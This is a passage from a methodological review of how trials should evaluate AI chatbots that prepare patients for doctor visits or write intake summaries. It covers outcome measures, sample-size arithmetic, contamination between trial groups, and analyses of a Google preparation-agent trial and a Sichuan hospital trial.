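- **Patients list only what they know to worry about.** Joan's ibuprofen isn't on her list, so a visit could address all five concerns and still miss the cause.

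### Recall

Brown and colleagues measured recall by asking patients about specific topics in telephone interviews and comparing their answers with recordings of what the oncologist had said. They scored recall as a percentage, which can mislead when consultations differ in how much information they contain. A patient who remembers 10 of 20 facts scores 50%, while one who remembers 13 of 30 scores 43% despite remembering more. The endorsed consultations in that trial were also shorter, so their advantage in recall could be partly because doctors said less.

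The timing of recall tests also matters, and Sansoni and colleagues note that it varied widely across trials of question lists. In the Sydney trial, all patients also received a tape of their consultation within a week, and how much they recalled was related to whether they had listened to it before the interview.

AI tools add a further difficulty because patients have two sources to remember. Joan could describe the treatment correctly because she read about it in the chat, and an interviewer would credit the doctor. She could also remember the chatbot's explanation instead of the doctor's. A useful recall interview would ask what the doctor thinks is wrong and what Joan is supposed to do next, and would count answers from the chat that contradict the doctor as errors.

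### Anxiety, measured more than once

Eight of the 12 trials that measured anxiety in the Cochrane review used the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, the standard instrument. Its "state" half has 20 statements about how the person feels at that moment, and scores run from 20 to 80. Because those feelings can pass quickly, the result can depend on when researchers measure them. In the larger Sydney trial, the sheet alone raised anxiety only briefly, so measuring it only at the clinic door would have shown harm, and measuring it only at a week would have shown no effect.

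People who use a tool at home then have to wait for their appointment, which most participants in those trials didn't. Joan might read on Monday that breathlessness with swollen ankles can mean heart failure, and then wait three nights to see her doctor. If the doctor reassures her on Thursday, a questionnaire in the waiting room afterwards would miss any worry she felt during those three days. Trials of pre-visit tools therefore need measurements before the chat, soon after it, on arrival, after the visit, and a week or two later.

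Patients want relief from anxiety, but lower anxiety doesn't always mean that a tool helped. *Patient and practitioners’ views on the most important outcomes*, an interview study in primary care, found that nearly half of patients said they had wanted relief from worry about serious illness from a recent consultation. A chat that blames Joan's symptoms on stress could give her that relief, and she might then cancel her appointment. Researchers should interpret a fall in anxiety alongside attendance and diagnosis.

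### Why satisfaction scores bunch near the top

Satisfaction is the most common outcome in the Cochrane review, measured in 23 of the 33 trials, but there is no single standard questionnaire for it. Most patients give high marks whatever happens. *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey* examines a commercial questionnaire used by American clinics and reports that 55% to 84% of answers were the highest possible, depending on the question. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and a common rule sets the threshold at 15% of people giving the top score. If 70% of control patients score 5 out of 5 and the rest score 4, even a perfect tool can raise the average score by only 0.3 points.

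Confidence ratings can also bunch at the top of the scale. *Impact of patient-accessible electronic medical records in rheumatology* tested a web portal and found that, before it opened, 45% of respondents already gave the top score for satisfaction with their rheumatologist and 29% for their own confidence in communicating. But control patients in the trial by Tao and colleagues averaged 3.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left plenty of room for improvement.

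High patient scores may not mean that care was good. For *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) filmed consultations at English practices with low communication scores and had four trained clinicians rate 56 of them. They chose half of the 56 from consultations that patients had marked down, yet the most common patient score was still 100 out of 100. Patients' scores correlated only weakly with the clinicians' ratings (0.29). Of the 19 consultations that the clinicians rated lowest, eight had patient scores of 75 or more. Burt and colleagues suspect that some patients are reluctant to criticise their doctor.

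A pre-visit tool can also affect satisfaction scores by changing what patients expect. Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues (2026), in the critical review *A move toward patient dissatisfaction*, repeat the point that two patients can receive the same care and report different satisfaction because their expectations differed. A tool that tells Joan to expect a blood test could leave her less satisfied with a doctor who rightly orders none. Pedersen and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to dissatisfaction, because a complaint shows that something went wrong, whereas a high score doesn't rule out problems. They cite interviews with 976 patients after a hospital stay, 45% of whom suggested improvements. They also distinguish satisfaction from patient experience, meaning reports of what happened. "Did the doctor explain what happens next?" is a better question for a trial than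 "How satisfied were you?"

### Shared decision-making

The two main instruments here are the OPTION scale and the Decisional Conflict Scale. On the OPTION scale, observers score a recorded consultation on 12 things a clinician can do to involve the patient, such as explaining the options. On the Decisional Conflict Scale, patients rate 16 statements about whether they feel informed, clear about what matters to them and sure of their choice, with higher scores meaning more doubt.

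OPTION measures what the clinician does, so it misses any thinking the patient did at home. If a patient arrives having already weighed up two treatments, a short conversation may be enough, but observers would score it low. The Decisional Conflict Scale misses mistaken beliefs, because a patient who is sure of one feels no conflict. A patient who wrongly believes that she needs a holiday and not a heart test would do very well on it. Doctors' own ratings don't solve these problems, as *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* reports that physicians tend to overestimate how much they share decisions.

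Trials of question lists offer little guidance. In *Impact of using question prompt list on shared decision-making*, Negarandeh, Yazdani and colleagues (2021) excluded 22 of the 24 articles on cancer patients that they read in full, mostly because the studies had not measured shared decision-making. The remaining two trials measured it with OPTION and found no significant effect. Han and colleagues later pooled two trials and found a small gain. With only two trials behind each result, it is still unclear whether question lists improve shared decision-making.

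Many visits also don't involve a choice for the patient and clinician to make together. On Thursday Joan needs an examination and probably some tests, and a decision about treatment may come weeks later. Shared decision-making is a better outcome to measure in trials where patients face a known choice, such as between cancer treatments, than in general practice trials.

### How to read consultation length

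Visit length is among the easiest outcomes to measure well, because researchers usually time consultations from recordings or clinic systems, but it is one of the hardest to interpret. A shorter visit could mean that the doctor already had the history and skipped the routine questions, or that the doctor accepted the summary's explanation and stopped looking for others. A longer one could mean that Joan mentioned her ankles and the doctor examined them, or that the doctor spent three minutes talking her out of something a chatbot had suggested. Researchers can tell these apart only by examining the content of the visit.

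In the trial by Middleton and colleagues, the agenda form and the doctors' training together added nearly four minutes to visits for each extra concern that patients raised. That is a large share of a ten-minute slot, but it is worthwhile if the concern is a symptom of heart failure. In the "something else" experiment, by contrast, far fewer concerns were left unaddressed and visit length did not change. Kinnersley and colleagues argue that how doctor and patient spend the time probably matters as much as the amount.

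Patients may also value longer visits in ways that only show up in later ratings. Östensson, Acuña Mora and colleagues (2025), in *Patient–Registered Nurse Communication*, surveyed 138 people who saw nurses at Swedish primary care centres. Right after the visit, ratings were about the same whether or not it had lasted ten minutes. Two weeks later, people with longer visits rated two of the three aspects of communication about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale. The study didn't randomise visit length, and nurses may have spent longer with patients they could help more.

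Trials should count all the time involved, including time outside the consultation. In the PreA trial, specialists spent 0.25 minutes reading each PreA report, compared with 0.07 for the bare control report. Adding this to the average consultation gives:

Control: 4.41 + 0.07 = 4.48 minutes of the doctor's time

PreA: 3.14 + 0.25 = 3.39 minutes of the doctor's time

The doctor saved 1.09 minutes, a little less than the 1.27 that the consultation times suggest. The patient spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot to save 1.27 with the doctor, a net loss of more than two minutes. That may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital, where specialist time is scarce. But this gain in efficiency doesn't show whether the patients were better off.

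### Diagnosis, tests and later health

The most direct measure of an intake tool is whether the patient gets the right diagnosis. Two or more clinicians review the records without knowing which group the patient was in. They do this weeks or months later, when test results and the course of the illness have made the diagnosis clearer. They can also judge whether the doctor ordered suitable tests. Counting tests isn't enough, because a tool that suggests tests may lead to more of them without finding more illness.

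A doctor's notes are not an independent check on a tool's report if the doctor read the report before writing them. Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with specialists' notes and found that the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and the tests in 70.7%. In most of the remaining cases the notes were blank. But the specialists had read the reports first, so agreement can rise when doctors adopt wrong suggestions, which is an error that a trial should be looking for.

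A trial that uses diagnosis as its outcome needs many patients. If 10% of control patients leave with a wrong diagnosis and a tool cuts this to 7%, the trial needs about 1,350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about twice the size of the groups in the PreA trial.

Researchers can use records of return visits, emergency attendance and hospital admissions to measure later care. They need to separate planned return visits from unplanned ones. Joan should come back if her doctor wants to repeat a blood test, but an unplanned return with worse breathlessness may be a bad outcome. Kinnersley and colleagues looked for data on patients' use of health services in the trials of question lists and found none.

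Better health is the goal, but few trials show an improvement. Kinnersley and colleagues cite an exception, a trial by Greenfield and colleagues (1988) in which patients reported better physical health after 20 minutes of coaching. Symptom scores shortly after the visit can mislead because the right treatment sometimes makes people feel worse at first.

### The test a surrogate must pass

Most of the outcomes above are surrogates, meaning that researchers use them because they are easy to measure and seem to indicate better care. Even when a surrogate predicts the real outcome, improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome. After a heart attack, irregular heartbeats predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large American trial, CAST, then compared two of these drugs with placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed.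 More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate has to do. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the two must be related. The hard condition is the last: once the surrogate is known, knowing which group the patient was in must add nothing to a prediction of the real outcome. In symbols, with S for the surrogate, Y for the real outcome and T for the group:

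P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Feeling prepared would fail as a surrogate if, among patients who felt well prepared, 90% of controls but only 80% of tool users left with the right diagnosis. The same feeling would then go with worse care among tool users. This failure is especially likely with an intake tool because the tool also affects care through the summary the doctor reads, which a rating of the patient's preparedness can't capture. Since Prentice, statisticians have also asked for evidence across many trials that a bigger effect on the surrogate goes with a bigger effect on the real outcome.

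Nobody can run that test for pre-visit tools yet, because it requires a series of trials that measured both. The older trials give little support for using question counts. On average, question lists and coaching led patients to ask more questions without any sign that they knew more, and in the 2001 Sydney trial recall and anxiety differed between groups that asked the same number. Feeling prepared has a similar problem, since in the Google trial it did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Addressing a patient's concerns needs less of this proof, because it is partly what people go to the doctor for and has some value even if their health turns out the same.

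### A recommended set

For preparation tools, the primary outcome should be the share of the concerns a patient lists before using the tool that are resolved by the end of the visit. Raters who don't know which group the patient was in would judge this from the recording and a short interview afterwards. The tool acts through the patient, and this is its most direct effect that matters to them. A trial using this outcome would also need a manageable number of patients. If the share varies between patients with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, about 190 patients in each group would be enough to detect a rise of ten points, before any allowance for patients who share a doctor.

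For intake tools, the primary outcome should be the share of patients who leave the visit with the right diagnosis or with tests suited to finding it. Clinicians should judge this from records that include the three months after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Tests count because many first visits, including Joan's, properly end without a diagnosis. This outcome is expensive to measure, but an intake tool gives the doctor an interpretation, and no cheaper measure would show whether that interpretation led to worse decisions.

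Each tool should take the other's primary outcome as a secondary one, even if a trial of a preparation tool is too small to say much about diagnosis. Both also need the following, along with a count of safety problems:

| Secondary outcome | How and when to measure it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | State scale before and after the chat, on arrival, after the visit and one to two weeks later | A rise may be brief, and false reassurance looks like a benefit |
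| Time | Consultation, the doctor's reading time and the patient's time with the tool | Time can move from doctor to patient without any saving |
| Recall of the plan | Telephone interview at one week, checked against the recording | Shows whether the chatbot's account displaced the doctor's |
| Attendance and later care | Missed or cancelled visits, unplanned returns and emergency visits over three months | Catches patients who never reached the consulting room |
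| Problems in the visit | A few questions about what happened and what went wrong | Has more room to change than a satisfaction score |

Trials can still report question counts and overall satisfaction so that readers can compare the results with the older research. But neither is a good test of whether a tool worked, because a good tool can reduce the number of questions and barely change satisfaction.

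## What can make a pre-visit tool look better or worse than it is?

A trial can measure the right outcome and still give a misleading result. The result is a difference between two groups, so it can change with what the control group does or which patients researchers count. Some of these distortions make a tool look better than it is, while others can hide either a benefit or a harm.

### What the control group gets

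A weak comparator makes a tool look better than it is. If some patients spend ten minutes with a chatbot while the others wait with nothing to do, part of the difference between the groups comes from spending ten minutes thinking about the appointment, which a good leaflet could also have prompted.

A stronger comparator removes the advantage a tool gets from a weak one, but the study then answers a different question. Comparing a tool with a paper question list shows whether AI improves on a cheap sheet that can't give wrong medical advice. Comparing it with an ordinary chatbot, as Google's researchers did, shows whether the tool's special design matters, but not whether either chatbot is better than nothing. Two chatbots that misled patients equally would score the same. A clinic deciding whether to send its patients a link to a tool needs a comparison with usual care, meaning whatever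 those patients would otherwise have done.

Many patients now use their own AI tools before appointments, so a control patient assigned to usual care may still use ChatGPT the night before. Raynes and Maese found that, among people who had recently used AI for health information, 69% of those under 30 and 43% of those 65 and over used it for research before seeing a doctor.

The effect on a trial is easy to work out. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% level, is roughly:

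n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / SMD² = 15.68 / SMD²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the SMD of 0.27 found for question lists, the formula gives 15.68 / 0.0729, or about 215 patients in each group. If half the control patients get the same benefit from a chatbot of their own, the control group's average rises by half the effect. The difference between the groups then falls to 0.135, and the trial needs about 860 patients in each group, four times as many.

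| Share of controls who get the same benefit elsewhere | Difference the trial would see (SMD) | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 215 |
| One in ten | 0.24 | 270 |
| One in three | 0.18 | 480 |
| Half | 0.135 | 860 |

One in ten is about right if control patients resemble American adults in general. Half is too high for most clinics but plausible for a trial that recruits keen chatbot users online. A trial of 215 patients per group would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference in the bottom row, so its researchers might well report that the tool didn't work.

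That smaller difference, 0.135, is the right figure for the clinic with the link, since it is what the link would add for its patients. It would mislead anyone asking whether preparing with AI helps at all, and it will go out of date as more patients use chatbots.

Control patients may use AI tools on their own, so researchers should ask every patient, after the visit and in the same words, which AI tools they used beforehand. Asking earlier would give control patients the idea of using one. Researchers shouldn't then exclude the control patients who did, because those left would be older and less interested in computers than the group given the tool. If the trial has funding for a third group, that group should get a paper list of questions. Comparing the tool with the list takes a large trial. If the tool achieved an SMD of 0.40 and the list 0.27, detecting the difference of 0.13 would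 take about 930 patients per group.

### Clinicians who see patients from both groups

When researchers randomise patients, the same doctor usually sees some with the tool and some without, and may carry habits from the prepared patients over to the others. Kinnersley and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to answering patients' question lists may start giving more information to all their patients, which would shrink the measured effect on every outcome. An intake tool seems more open to this contamination because its summaries give the doctor well-organised histories to copy. It may also save time that the doctor then spends on control patients.

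Randomising clinicians avoids most of this carry-over, because each doctor sees either only patients who used the tool or only patients who did not. Some carry-over is still possible if doctors in the two groups share what they learn.

The price is that patients of the same doctor resemble each other. Some doctors run long consultations with everybody, so a doctor's twentieth patient adds less information than a patient of somebody new. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance, as the share of all the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between clinicians. The design effect turns it into a penalty on sample size:

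Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

With 20 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes of patients who see the same clinician, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A trial with 400 patients then has the statistical power of one with about 205 independent patients. Matching 215 independent patients per group would take about 420 patients per group, or 21 clinicians.

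Each extra patient per clinician adds less information than the one before. If the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician have a correlation of 0.05, those patients provide at most as much information as 20 independent patients (1 / 0.05), however many the clinician sees. A trial that needs 215 independent patients per group therefore needs at least 11 clinicians in each. Ten of the 33 older trials in the Cochrane review involved fewer than five clinicians in total.

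When researchers randomise clinicians or sites but analyse patients as if they were independent, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and chance differences between doctors or sites look like effects of the tool. Three of the Cochrane trials did this, two after randomising clinicians and one after randomising sites. Kinnersley and colleagues pooled the results again without these three trials and found little change.

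Randomising clinicians isn't always worth it. At a design effect of 1.95, randomising patients gives more statistical power unless contamination passes on more than about 28% of the benefit to control patients, although contamination below that level will still make the estimate somewhat too small. Randomising patients seems the better default for a preparation tool, whose output the doctor never sees. The choice is harder for an intake tool.

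### A trial that randomised doctors and then patients

Researchers can also measure contamination directly by randomising both physicians and patients. Researchers at Stanford, Peking University and the University of Hong Kong planned to do this with 210 physicians at one Chinese hospital (Chen, 2025, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, a public trial registration). A computer would assign 140 physicians to an exposed group and 70 to an unexposed group, balanced on characteristics such as seniority, specialty and workload. Half of the patients who booked online with an exposed physician would get a chatbot link with their confirmation, and the other half would get only the confirmation. Patients who booked with an unexposed physician would not get the link.

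This produces three groups of patients: those given a link to the chatbot, control patients who saw the same doctors, and patients whose doctors saw no one with a link. Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing the last two tests for contamination, because those patients differ only in whether their doctor was also seeing people with the chatbot. If the exposed doctors had changed their habits, care would differ between these two groups.

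*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 17,676 visits over about a month at a public hospital in Sichuan, with 117 exposed and 62 unexposed physicians. The chatbot was a preparation tool that answered patients' questions before the visit and sent nothing to the physician. Among the exposed physicians' patients, being offered the chatbot cut the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

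Those changes match the advice in the chat logs. When the chatbot mentioned a test, it recommended it without any caution 94.5% of the time. It added a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and to about 90% for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability. That may be right, though a careful doctor answering a stranger's text would also rather suggest a test than a drug. Chen and colleagues also gave the patients' opening messages to six other language models, and all six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time.

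That last result matters for the comparator problem because, in a city where control patients consult ordinary chatbots, both groups would get a similar push towards tests. A trial would then find little difference between them even if AI was changing everyone's care. The Sichuan hospital's patients were mostly rural, and the researchers consider their low use of AI an advantage. Even so, the unexposed physicians guessed that 16.2% of their patients had used AI before the visit.

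The control patients of exposed doctors and the patients of unexposed doctors received indistinguishable care, so there was no sign of contamination. The gap between the two groups of doctors also closed as soon as the experiment ended. This is good evidence that seeing a few prepared patients doesn't change a doctor's habits. But patients opened the chatbot before only 998 visits, or eight or nine per exposed doctor in a month, so many doctors may not have noticed a pattern.

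The contamination test also compares different doctors, so the design effect applies to it. If the correlation were 0.05 here too, the 5,838 control visits would count as about 1,700 independent visits, and the 6,010 unexposed visits as about 1,000. A simple comparison of prescribing rates would then have a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, more than half the size of the direct effect. Chen and colleagues improved on this by following each doctor from week to week, but they could still have missed a small amount of contamination.

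The direct comparison doesn't have this problem, because each doctor saw patients of both kinds. The estimates for prescribing and testing barely lost precision when the researchers accounted for patients sharing a doctor. The registration lists visit length as a primary outcome, but the main results don't report it, so the trial hasn't shown whether prepared patients took up more of a nine-minute consultation.

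### Patients who never open the tool

Patients in the chatbot group of the Sichuan trial were sent a link, but they used the chatbot in only 17.1% of visits. Comparing those users with the control group would have been misleading, because users were younger, more often employed, and more often on their first visit of the trial period. Doctors prescribed less often at first visits (81%, against 87% overall) and ordered tests more often (28%, against 23%). Even a chatbot with no effect would therefore have seemed to reduce prescriptions and increase testing.

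Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. It estimates the effect of offering the tool, which is the effect a clinic gets when it sends out links. Only two of the 33 trials in the Cochrane review were reported to have used it.

Including patients who never opened the tool in the analysis dilutes its measured effect. If a chatbot had a standardized mean difference of 0.27 among its users but only 17% of patients opened it, the difference between the groups would be under 0.05, and detecting that would take about 7,400 patients per group. Measured harms shrink in the same way. A tool that misled every user would look nearly harmless if few people used it, and the harm would become apparent only when a later version was widely used.

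Researchers can estimate the effect among users without giving up randomisation, by dividing the effect of the offer by the share who took it up. In the Sichuan trial:

Prescriptions: −4.6 / 0.17 ≈ −27 points

Tests: 2.7 / 0.17 ≈ +16 points

This works only if the offer had no effect on people who ignored the chatbot, which is doubtful here. The hospital also sent the chatbot group a separate message urging them to use the tool before their visit. If the message led some of them to look up their symptoms elsewhere, the result of the division includes changes the chatbot didn't cause.

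The results for traditional Chinese medicine are another reason to doubt the larger figures. The chatbot mentioned such medicine in 11% of its replies, and conversations averaged about 1.25 exchanges, so it came up in at most 14% of conversations. Yet the estimated fall in prescriptions for it among users is 13 percentage points. If specific warnings caused this fall, nearly every conversation that mentioned the medicine must have prevented a prescription. General caution about drugs may explain some of the fall, and the interval is wide, from about 5 to 21 points. The true effect among users is probably towards the smaller end of that range.

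A trial should therefore report the effect of offering the tool as its main result. It should also report the estimated effect on users, which gives a rough idea of what would happen if most patients took up the tool but rests on an assumption that randomisation doesn't guarantee.

### Patients missing from the analysis

Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start, but leaving people out of the analysis afterwards can undo that. If a chatbot wrongly reassures some patients and they cancel, an analysis of completed visits alone leaves out the people it harmed most, which makes the tool look better than it is. But if the chatbot correctly reassures people with minor complaints and they stay at home, the users who do attend will be sicker on average than the control patients, and the same analysis will make the tool look worse than it is.

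Chen and colleagues analysed only completed visits, because a missed appointment leaves no clinical record. Patients missed 6.6% of appointments, and the rate was similar in all three groups, so this exclusion probably had little effect on the results. A trial should at least report that rate for each group. It is better to follow up the missing patients by telephone, since equal numbers can miss appointments for different reasons.

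Survey results leave out far more people. In the Sichuan trial, patients completed surveys for 640 visits in the chatbot group (11%) and 789 in the control group (13.5%). Patients offered the chatbot were less likely to be very satisfied (83.3%, against about 86%) and to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice (84.5%, against 90%).

Had the chatbot group answered at the control group's rate, there would have been about 148 more replies. If all of those patients had been very satisfied, the share would rise to 86% and the gap in satisfaction would vanish. If all of them had intended to follow the advice fully, the share would reach only 87%, still short of 90%. The result on following advice is therefore less sensitive to the missing replies than the one on satisfaction, though neither is strong when about seven in eight patients didn't answer. Missing replies could also have skewed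 Google's two-week follow-up survey.

### Volunteers unlike other patients

People who volunteer for a chatbot trial tend to like chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of American college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. The figures were 48% for people with upper incomes and 28% for those with lower incomes. Volunteers will probably open the tool, type fluently and notice when an answer makes no sense, which makes the tool look better than it would among a clinic's ordinary patients. But volunteers in the control group are also the most likely to use a chatbot of their own, which makes the tool look worse by comparison. No one can tell in advance which distortion will be larger.

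Evaluators can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who is offered the tool from everyone with an appointment, as the Sichuan trial did. Its patients were 45 years old on average, 44% were farmers, and the low take-up was one of its findings. The trial still missed the roughly one-third of patients who walked in without booking online. A trial in any clinic also misses people who use AI because they have no clinic to go to. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 18% of people who used AI tools for health information said that not having a regular provider was a major reason.

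### Patients and doctors who know the group

Patients who know they have received something new often rate it generously, and control patients may be disappointed to have missed out. Both make the tool look better on anything patients report about themselves. The bias doesn't always favour the tool, though. In Sichuan, patients offered a chatbot thought their visits went slightly less smoothly. The best way to blind patients is to give the control group a plain chatbot, so that neither group knows which version is being tested. If the control group receives usual care, patients can't be blinded, so the main outcome shouldn't be one they rate themselves.

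Blinding doctors is easier with preparation tools than with intake tools. The Sichuan physicians didn't know an experiment was under way, but 80.6% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor about the chatbot, so doctors could often tell who had used one. In the PreA trial, specialists could immediately tell the groups apart because the control reports were bare.

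Researchers can still blind the people who judge the outcome in every study design. Before raters assess a recorded consultation, someone outside the rating team should remove remarks such as "the chatbot told me". Before they review a diagnosis, someone should take the tool's report out of the record. Otherwise, raters who believe in AI or dislike it can unintentionally bias the result.

### Endorsement, coaching and other extras

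Doctors in a pilot clinic have usually agreed to take part because they like the idea, and they may ask each patient what the tool suggested. That makes the tool look better than it will in a clinic where nobody mentions it. An indifferent doctor can make the same tool look worse, as the 2001 Sydney trial suggests.

Coaching, reminder calls and help with typing from staff make it hard to tell how much of a benefit came from the tool itself. If a nurse spends five minutes helping Joan with the chatbot, Joan may remember the ibuprofen because the nurse asked about it. In one of the Cochrane trials (Lewis and colleagues, 1991), only the doctors who saw patients from the intervention group received training, so no analysis could separate the effect of preparing the patient from that of training the doctor.

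Evaluators can deal with an extra in two sound ways. The simpler one is to give it to both groups, so that control patients get the same nurse and the same five minutes with a paper list. The other is to randomise it separately, as Middleton's trial did with its agenda form and doctor training. A trial of a pre-visit tool could do this with endorsement, but it would need enough doctors to test it, because endorsement varies by doctor and the design effect increases the sample size required.

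A tool can also combine several interventions, as when an intake summary includes both a history and a suggested diagnosis. A trial of the whole tool can't show which part helped, or whether the diagnosis reduced the benefit of a good history. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (2026), the entry for a trial by researchers at Cornell and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a design that separates them by giving some visits no AI support, some a summary, and some a summary with a diagnosis. With about 50 visits in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.56 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily miss a real difference between the two kinds of summary.

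### Summaries nobody read

An intake tool can fail because the doctor doesn't use its output during the visit. Joan's doctor might be running late, take the history in the usual way, and open the summary afterwards to copy it into the notes. Unread summaries hide both a tool's benefits and its harms. Suppose reading a tool's summaries raises wrong diagnoses from 10% to 13%, but doctors read only six in ten. A trial would then show a rise from 10% to 11.8%, and it would need nearly three times as many patients to detect it.

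Software can record when a doctor opened each summary and how long it stayed on the screen, and every trial of an intake tool should collect these data. Doctors may open a summary without reading it, so it also helps to ask a sample of them, straight after the visit, what the summary contained. The main comparison should be between the groups as randomised, with the share of summaries read reported next to it. Researchers should not compare visits where the doctor read the summary with visits where the doctor didn't, because doctors may read most carefully when a case puzzles them, which would make the summaries seem to cause the difficulty.

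## Do AI tools that prepare patients leave them better prepared?

People who use a purpose-built preparation tool feel more prepared for their appointment than people who use a plain chatbot. That is the main finding of Google's trial, the most detailed test of such a tool so far. Nobody yet knows whether using the tool also leads to a better appointment.

### What Google compared

Tan and colleagues, who work at Google, recruited American adults through the Google Health app on Android phones between November 2025 and May 2026. The participants' average age was about 50, and a third were preparing to see a specialist. The researchers excluded people whose visit concerned mental health, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy, which are among the hardest topics to raise with a doctor.

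The researchers randomised people in a 1:2:2 ratio to a control chatbot or one of two versions of the preparation agent, one of which was instructed to keep its replies under 70 words. The two agents gave similar results, so the researchers combined them for the main analysis. All three chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked the same on screen. They differed only in instructions that users never saw.

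The agent's hidden instructions break its five stages, from gathering context to the final recap, into ten steps. One of these, the medication review, matters a lot for Joan. Before the chat, users choose what they want help with. If Joan ticks "my relevant medical history", the agent should ask for everything she takes, including non-prescription medicines, so the ibuprofen will probably come up. If she ticks only the option about questions and topics, the review is optional.

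The control chatbot had far shorter instructions. It was to respond as it normally would, keep to health, and avoid medical advice. It also had to keep a summary sheet, with suggested headings such as "Questions to Ask Your Doctor". People using ChatGPT at home don't get such a sheet unless they ask for one, so this control was already a modest preparation tool, and the agent's lead over an ordinary chatbot might be larger than its lead over the control. Newer models could shrink the lead, because they may ask good follow-up questions without detailed instructions. Google's researchers had already switched to a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, when they sorted the conversations for analysis.

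### What patients and clinicians thought of the conversations

The table shows the share of conversations rated 4 or 5 out of 5 by patients straight after the chat, and by the blinded clinicians, who later reviewed 272 of them. In the clinicians' rows, a conversation counts towards the share only if every stage was rated 4 or 5.

| Rating | Rated by | Control chatbot | Preparation agents |
|---|---|---|---|
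| Felt prepared | Patients | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Knew what to ask | Patients | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Confident of making the most of the visit | Patients | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Satisfied with the tool | Patients | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Would use it again | Patients | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| Comprehensive | Clinicians | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Fitted the patient's situation | Clinicians | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Medically appropriate | Clinicians | 91.6% | 93.7% |
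| Medically safe | Clinicians | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The differences in all five patient ratings were statistically significant, as were those in comprehensiveness and fit.

The comprehensiveness result slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because the clinicians scored each conversation on the same five stages that the agent, but not the control chatbot, was instructed to follow. The stage closest to a question prompt list was the topics to raise with the doctor, which clinicians rated comprehensive in 89.0% of the agents' conversations and 88.5% of the control's. The agents' topics fit the individual patient better, though (98.9% against 92.3%). So the structured tool mostly improved other parts of the conversation, such as the explanation of what would happen at the visit.

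Safety ratings were similar, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference. The agents' safety rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the control's, with a 95% interval from about 8 points lower to 3 points higher. Most of the shortfall came in the first stage, where clinicians judged whether the tool had told patients with warning symptoms to seek care immediately. About 11 of the agents' 189 conversations scored below 4 at that stage, compared with two of the control's 83. Clinicians rated five of the concise agent's 97 conversations (5.2%) useful but less than fully safe or appropriate, and none of the standard agent's. That difference could be chance, though shorter replies do leave less room for a warning.

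### From 5,960 people to 59 visits

Few of the people whom Google randomised contributed to these results.

| Stage | Control | Agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | about 1,190 | about 4,770 | 5,960 |
| Began a conversation | 321 | 1,335 | 1,656 |
| Included in the analysis | 135 | 667 | 802 |
| Surveys right after the chat | 79 | 381 | 460 |
| Reported a visit within two weeks | 13 | 46 | 59 |

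(The split in the top row assumes that the 1:2:2 ratio held exactly. The last two rows count survey replies, and a few people replied more than once.)

The largest drop in participants, from 5,960 to 1,656, does little to bias the comparison. People who never began a conversation couldn't know which version they had, so their absence shouldn't favour any group. About 27% of the control group and 28% of the agent groups began one. The drop does limit what the trial can show about ordinary patients, because these people had already opted in to an experiment on their phones and most still didn't begin a conversation.

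The next loss is more worrying because it came after people had started using their chatbot. Tan and colleagues dropped conversations that were empty or not about health, that began outside the visit-preparation entry point, or that concerned an excluded condition. Of the users who had begun, 42% in the control group and 50% in the agent group remained. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred trials. These exclusions depart from intention to treat, and the researchers call their approach "modified".

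The most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the agent opens with a question. Some idle users will answer when it asks what kind of doctor they are seeing, and go on to have a health conversation. The control chatbot waits for users to start, so these users would have left. The agent groups therefore include some people whose counterparts are missing from the control group. These extra people raised the agents' scores if they liked being led by questions, but probably lowered them if they were only half interested.

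A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Had the agents kept 42% of those who began, they would have had about 560 people in the analysis, so roughly 106 of the 667 are extra, or 16%. Suppose every one of those extra people felt prepared. The share among the rest would then be:

(73.8 − 16) / 0.84 ≈ 69%

That is still 12 points above the control group's 57%, though the gap would not quite be statistically significant with so few control surveys. So the uneven exclusions could explain some of the result, but probably not all of it.

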